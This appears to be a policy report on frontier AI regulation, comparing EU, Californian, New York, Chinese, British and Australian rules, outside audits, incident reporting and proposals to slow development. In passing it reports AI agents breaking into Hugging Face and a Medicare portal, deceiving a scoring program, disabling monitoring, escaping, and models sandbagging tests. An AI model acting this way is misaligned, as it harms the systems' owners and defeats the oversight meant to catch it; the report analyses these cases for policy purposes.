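| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Stricter duties normally start at 10^25 training operations | Publish, meet a state standard, stop on order | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 training operations | Publish, follow | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
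| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California | Publish, follow | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Similar approach to California's | Publish, follow, undergo audits | Enforced by the state | Audits from 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Ability to influence public opinion, for the security assessment | Meet a state standard, stop on order | Warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |

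The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's equals 11 days. Fines for several violations can add up, and bad publicity may hurt more than a fine, but California's penalty alone would rarely make breaking the law unprofitable.

### The EU's rules and its Code of Practice

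Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Article 55 also requires providers of all systemic-risk models to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

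Article 55 is a state standard, but it is vague because it does not define an acceptable level of risk. The July 2025 Code of Practice adds detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, and report to the Commission's AI Office on how each new model meets them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. The EU therefore still relies largely on limits that developers propose, although the AI Office can challenge them.

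On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Corrective measures can include restricting a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

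So far the Commission has mostly asked providers for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

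On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible. No fine or formal investigation under the rules for general-purpose models appears to have followed by early December.

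The response to the July breach was slow, though the Commission could not enforce the rules until August and normally begins with requests for information. A more lasting problem is that the Act's reach before a model's release is unclear. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, so lawyers could argue over how far the Act applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. Taking a model off the European market also would not stop an experiment in California.

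A recent European ban shows how legislators can set a standard for safeguards without prescribing a method. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image tool can fall under the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the tool lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it. Providers can use filters, refusal training, cleaner training data or other measures to meet this standard. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

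A similar rule for biological weapons would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can recognise a forbidden image, but they may not know whether an answer would help someone make a virus. The rule would still require the developer to show that its safeguards work.

### California's enforceable promises

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, security of the model weights and risks from internal use.

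SB 53 does not specify how strict the thresholds or safeguards should be. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for their legal obligations, so a promise in their better-known safety policies may not be enforceable under this part of the law. The law does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

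California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

These definitions exclude many worrying events. The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would count as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute that, since the agents were mostly trying to deceive a scoring program. A later case may fit the definition better. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California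 Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI discovered that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His claims include public nuisance and unfair competition, which apply regardless of how much computing power a model needed. He alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, general law could give developers a stronger reason to keep their promises than SB 53's fines do. But a court acts after the event, and a judgment could take years.

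### China's approach

China regulates the service a company offers, regardless of the model's size. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, the provider has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

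Western laws lack a measurable standard like this, but it mainly controls content, including political content. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The Interim Measures also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an accident during an internal test.

### Why laws count training operations

Lawmakers need some way to decide which models to regulate before anyone knows how dangerous they are. The EU and California use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common approximation is

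operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are those it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. California uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data.

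Compute is a useful trigger for legal duties because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can check it against hardware records. California's law requires officials to consider such points when they recommend new definitions. Dangerous capabilities would be a more relevant trigger, but nobody can test for them before the model exists.

### How the thresholds erode

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a model that needs C operations today will need C/g^t operations in t years. With a threefold improvement each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations needs only

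10^26 / 3^3 = 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

three years later. A developer could then match the ability of a model at California's limit and stay well below even the EU's. It would slip under the EU's limit after about two years and one month (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years).

Some strong models already fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, competed with leading models of the time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's limit.

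How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If officials want early information about the most capable models, they can ignore older levels of ability, because the newest models will probably still exceed the threshold. But a model that can help someone make a virus is no less dangerous when better models exist. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

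Neither threshold includes the computing power a model uses on tasks after training. Generating or reading a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network, its median run used 73.1 million tokens. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.5 × 10^19 operations to process that many tokens, or roughly one seven-millionth of California's threshold.

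Counting the compute a model uses while working on a task would add almost nothing to its training total, but that compute can determine whether an attack succeeds. A user who lets a model work for 15 hours may get far more out of it than one would expect from its training compute.

### Possible remedies

Lowering the thresholds is the simplest remedy. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, while California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But to offset threefold annual gains, the EU would have to cut its threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 operations after three years. The threshold would reach 10^23 after just over four years, the level at which a model starts to count as general-purpose under Commission guidelines. Nearly every general-purpose model would then face the strictest rules,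 including many that pose little risk.

Legislators could also regulate companies according to their size. Anthropic has proposed covering developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Research spending is a useful measure of size because a company may invest heavily long before it earns much. But these rules would not cover a small team with an efficient model, and SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts such developers from writing a framework.

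A trigger based on capability would match the danger most closely, but a developer might test its model carelessly to avoid new duties, and models can recognise tests or underperform on them. It seems best to combine triggers, so that compute and spending determine who has to test, and the results determine what safeguards they need. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which would cover some of the exceptions, provided its staff learn about them in time.

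### California's law against the ten British gaps

The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute gets access to models only because companies cooperate, and it has no power to hold back a release. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. Checking California's SB 53 for the same gaps is also useful, because New York and Illinois have similar laws.

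| Gap in the UK | Does SB 53 fill it? | Laws elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harm and risk | Partly: it defines catastrophe, but companies set their own thresholds | The EU also relies largely on company criteria |
| Legal power to access models | No | EU |
| Independent verification | Barely: companies describe how they use outside assessors | EU; Illinois from 2028 |
| Controls on training and internal use | Partly: companies send the state summaries of internal risks, normally every three months | EU, in part |
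| Safety evidence before release | Partly: companies publish it by the day of release, but nobody has to approve it | China requires an assessment before many public launches |
| Incident reporting | Mostly, but only for a narrow class of incidents | EU, New York, Illinois |
| Power to stop a model | No | EU, China |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No | Little anywhere; the EU withholds some open-source exemptions from systemic-risk models |
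| Liability and redress | Only fines, which the attorney general must seek | General law; EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly: it covers staff who work on serious safety risks | EU; Connecticut |

California does best on incident reporting and leaves three gaps entirely open. The EU's powers would fill two of these gaps: access to models and the power to stop them. No law in the table deals adequately with the release of dangerous open weights.

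The question of acceptable risk is also mostly unanswered. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the MPs want ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because ministers are accountable to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Separating AISI from the regulator makes sense because companies may be less candid with AISI if it can also punish them.

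The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead emphasised an international agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he hopes G20 countries will sign a compact in November 2027. The committee acknowledges that Britain needs other countries' help because most leading developers are in the United States and China. But an agreement in a year's time would not give AISI a legal right to test models now.

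### New duties under discussion

California may add the two kinds of duty that SB 53 lacks. In November, a state report written with advice from four outside experts recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and proposed a power to order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News. Kuang (2026) had reported in September, in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he once vetoed, including this "kill switch".

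Under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, to issue an emergency order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger passed and investigate afterwards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to show they can shut their models down.

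The report also recommends licensed auditors, faster incident reporting and possible limits on using AI to build AI. These recommendations are not binding without legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January.

On 10 November, Australia announced a broader plan and published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier companies: to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them. The last duty could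 help the law keep pace with the technology, because the regulator could change a standard without waiting for parliament. The government has not published a bill or a starting date, or decided whether to define a frontier company by compute, capability, revenue or something else.

The US Congress has several proposals but has passed none, according to Tam, and the White House Accord is voluntary. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could therefore cost about $91 million, far more than the $1 million maximum in California.

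### Anthropic's narrow power to block

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts reports that the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and undergo regular outside reviews. It would also override some state laws on these subjects.

The government could block a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order.

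California's officials could act before a judge heard the case, while Anthropic's bill would make the department go to court first. The difference matters most when a model is already causing damage. But neither power would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Both would be more useful for preventing a planned release or the next run of a dangerous experiment.

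A narrow power is harder for officials to abuse. They might use a broad one to punish a company they dislike or favour its competitor, and the federal government has already directed Anthropic to restrict two models although Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. A hearing would protect against such abuse. But the evidence needed to prove a risk of $1 billion in damage may exist only inside the company, and tests often cannot show whether a risk is high or low. As written, the bill would leave the government unable to act in many of the uncertain cases in which Anthropic has applied safeguards as a precaution.

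### The case against binding rules

Opponents of binding rules worry that legislators will write the wrong requirements into law. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, treats the danger of setting the wrong requirements as one side of the evidence dilemma. On this view, SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later laws while letting companies choose their methods.

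This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but not against all state standards. A rule that safeguards must reliably prevent a certain harm can stay useful for several generations of models, and so can a power to inspect them. Developers' disclosures are useful evidence only if officials can check them. Ziosi thinks California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information on serious incidents.

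Cost is a weaker objection to regulation for large companies than for small ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 2% for one that earns $500 million and 50% for one that earns $20 million. Strict rules can therefore protect large companies from competitors, which is a reason to be suspicious when a large developer drafts its own regulation. Exempting small developers from most duties, as California does, largely solves this problem. But the exemption also covers any small developer whose model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms will make such models cheaper to build. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring the full paperwork only from large companies and applying a few rules to everyone, such as a duty to test a highly capable model before publishing its weights.

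Companies also object to having to follow a different law in each state. So far, the burden looks manageable because New York and Illinois have largely followed California's approach. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. The differences between states will grow if California adopts its new proposals and other states do not.

A single federal law would be simpler, and Congress has a better claim than one state to set rules for a national industry. But a federal law that replaced stronger state laws would reduce companies' duties. Newsom wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, while Anthropic's bill would replace some state rules. Replacing them would be easier to defend if the federal law at least matched California's existing duties and let officials order companies to stop even when the evidence is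 uncertain.

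## Outside checks and incident reporting

Officials can't stop a dangerous model until they know it is dangerous, and most of the evidence is inside the company that built it. Outsiders can inspect the company, or the law can require it to report what went wrong.

### Four kinds of check

People often use the word "audit" for four different kinds of outside check on an AI developer. In outside testing, independent experts examine a model, as AISI did with its simulated network. In a compliance audit, an auditor compares what a company does with its safety policy or with the law. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. In a state inspection, officials use legal powers to compel a company to provide documents or access.

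| Check | Access it needs | Who usually pays | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The model, preferably before release and without its safeguards | The developer, donors or, for government institutes, taxpayers | Events during training and internal use; abilities the model hides |
| Compliance audit | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The company under audit | Dangers that the policy ignores |
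| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, staff and unreleased models | Donors or the company | Whatever they have no time to read or no permission to see |
| State inspection | Whatever the law allows | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Problems that inspectors do not know to ask about |

Outside checks find different problems, so one cannot replace another. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A test beforehand might have shown that the model tended to break into systems, but it could not have revealed this break-in. An auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its own rules on notifying victims, and would have found no fault if those rules set no deadline. An embedded evaluator could have seen the company's internal record of the break-in and asked why nobody had told Australia. An inspector could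 have demanded that record, but only with some reason to suspect that it existed.

### Voluntary access and the first embedded evaluators

Governments mostly test models with developers' consent, as AISI does in Britain. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, announced voluntary agreements on 5 May 2026 that give it access to several leading developers' models before release, EY reports. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order.

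A voluntary review can still affect a release, as it did with GPT-5.6. But a company can refuse the review or provide the model too late for thorough tests. The public may learn little either way, because the order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

Embedded evaluators are a newer kind of outside check. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems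 as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

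OpenAI's arrangements with Transluce and Apollo Research are narrower, since each covers a set subject for a few weeks or months. Evaluators can answer a specific question well in that time, but they will not see incidents that happen after they leave.

It is too early to say how much embedded evaluators find. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. Public disagreement about methods is a good sign, because a company that wanted only publicity would be unlikely to accept it.

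On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own commitment. But an auditor who reviews a company's controls has a different job from an evaluator who works there, so a company could appoint one without the other. The Accord has no legal force, and Amodei now wants legislation to cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

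### Auditors who depend on the company

States are starting to build an auditing profession. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028, and California has passed two laws, described in Random Lengths News. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. California's November recommendations would go further by requiring companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

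The registry may keep out incompetent auditors, but a company that chooses freely from the list can still pick the most lenient one. An auditor who reports serious faults also risks losing the client. NDTV reports that experts already have this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own evaluators.

There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors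 reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their emissions.

California or Illinois could copy much of this by assigning auditors and collecting their fees in a common fund. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney again, and a second auditor could confirm that an AI company ran a certain test on a certain day, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a model's risk is low.

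To limit financial influence, Anthropic requires that embedded evaluators hold no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can probably afford this independence, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline to invite it again. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers worry about this kind of influence.

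### Too few people

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would rather have the six researchers than none, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

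A rough calculation supports him. Six people who each read one record of a model's work every ten minutes, eight hours a day, 240 days a year, would read about 69,000 records a year. If the company produced a billion records in that time, they would read about one in 14,500. Evaluators therefore have to focus on whether the company's own monitoring works, and read samples to check it.

People who can do this work are in high demand. Since contributing to the Carnegie paper on California's law, one of Ziosi's co-writers has joined Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though there is nothing improper in them. Illinois will need more people from the same field for its audits in 2028. A government that wants its own inspectors has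 to start training them well before its law takes effect.

### Incidents and near misses

Incidents range from trivial to serious. Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that was asked only to book gym classes, but booked them further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. In a far more serious incident, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A near miss is a case where a model could have caused harm, but a safeguard or luck prevented it.

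Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, but there could be too many to report one by one. If a model tries something forbidden once in every million runs, a billion runs produce 1,000 attempts. A workable rule might require immediate notice whenever a model gets into someone else's system, and regular totals of attempts that safeguards blocked.

SB 53 is much narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred.

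Both deadlines are for reports to state officials. The victim often needs the information sooner, because it has to fix the vulnerability the model exploited.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

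OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September.

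If 12 August counts as the date of discovery, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to report it. The table shows the latest date Australia would have heard from OpenAI under different rules, assuming the rules applied.

| Rule | Latest notice | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 10 September | 83 |
| California: 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 69 |
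| New York: 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| Notice on the day of discovery | 12 August | 54 |

Even the strictest deadline would have left 54 of the 83 days of delay, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't speed up detection. If OpenAI had noticed the break-in within a day and then used all of California's 15 days, Australia would have known within 16 days.

Such a deadline can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare case because it searched its old records, and if it had not, the time limit would never have started. Lawmakers could require companies to monitor their agents and search past runs regularly, or they could start the time limit when a competent developer should have noticed the incident. Monitoring is now a realistic demand, since OpenAI says its new system flagged the September escape within minutes.

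Neither state's deadline would have helped. The break-in injured nobody, so it probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California, and a report to Californian officials would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that notification is currently voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

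The government was also slow, taking nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. That is only about a tenth of the 92 days since the break-in, but a dedicated contact point for AI companies would be a cheap improvement.

### Australia's Rapid Review

The government ordered a Rapid Review of the case in September. It has published the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The omission is serious because Services Australia helped conduct the review and so helped judge its own response.

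The review recommends considering compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. This would cover far more than SB 53 does. The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. It asks officials to consider a criminal offence for a developer whose model does harm and who "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

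The government accepted all 18 recommendations, though agreeing to "consider" a duty commits it to little. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further, saying that legislation planned for 2027 would make reporting compulsory. The length of the reporting period is still unclear, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the June break-in. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

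The proposals on protection and punishment conflict. Fear of prosecution gives a company a reason not to report incidents, but if reporting earns it immunity, it has less reason to prevent the next one. Australia already has "limited use" protections in other areas, which Piper Alderman explains restrict when officials can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that provided it. A parliamentary committee has suggested extending these protections to AI companies. That seems a fair compromise as long as officials can still punish the underlying conduct using evidence from elsewhere, and companies that report late lose the protection.

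### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously within the company and give those who do monthly updates. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers with other duties who notice a danger, may not be covered.

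METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would give employees another way to raise concerns. Such interviews are more important given the fear reported at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers.

### Secrecy and security

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets, since details of training could help competitors and details of how a model gets round its safeguards could help criminals. Evaluators who work with several developers could carry information between them, which is why Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

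Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small non-profit will probably never defend itself as well as a large AI company, so it is safer for evaluators to work on the company's premises and hardware than to take material off-site. Giving six more people such access adds little to the risk already posed by the company's own staff.

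These dangers are a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. NDTV reports that, to judge a risk, an evaluator can need information that a company regards as a trade secret. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. When METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, readers cannot tell who is right. A regulator with the power to read the full text could settle the dispute without making the text public.

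Incident reports raise a similar problem, because publishing one before the victim has fixed the flaw would help other attackers. In the Medicare case, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent. A short delay is reasonable while the flaw is being fixed, but an agency may also want one to avoid embarrassment. The law could require the developer to tell the victim and the regulator immediately, and to publish an account once the victim has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. SB 53 allows more secrecy than this, because it exempts incident reports from public records requests and has the state publish only anonymised summaries once a year. That is too slow for other companies to learn from a failure while they are still running similar models.

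## Proposals to slow development until safeguards catch up

Inspectors, auditors and monitoring systems take time to put in place, and models keep improving in the meantime. Some politicians and researchers, and since September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, therefore want to slow development of the most capable models. They disagree about what a slowdown should involve.

A pause stops an activity, such as all training of frontier models, for a limited time, while a ban stops it permanently. A waiting period allows development but makes a company wait a set number of days before a particular step. A conditional rule lets a company go past a capability threshold only once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

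The choice between a fixed waiting period and a conditional rule matters most if safety research is slow. A waiting period ends on schedule even if the research has made no progress. A conditional rule could delay a company for years, but the delay could be as short as a day if officials accept weak evidence that its conditions have been met.

### The argument for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. The argument has four premises:

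1. Capabilities improve faster than safeguards do.
2. The growing gap creates a risk of severe harm.
3. Developers and governments would use extra time to narrow the gap.
4. A slowdown can hold even though companies and countries compete.

The case for a slowdown depends on all four. If developers wasted the time, a slowdown would only postpone the harm, and if rivals ignored it, the least careful developers would take the lead.

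### How much AI speeds up AI research

The worry that safeguards will fall behind now centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The partial form, in which models help human researchers, is already routine. Amodei thinks that no current model can carry out the full form, in which no human takes part, but that one may be able to in the near future.

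Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic's analysis found no sustained twofold acceleration.

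Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

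METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic's progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

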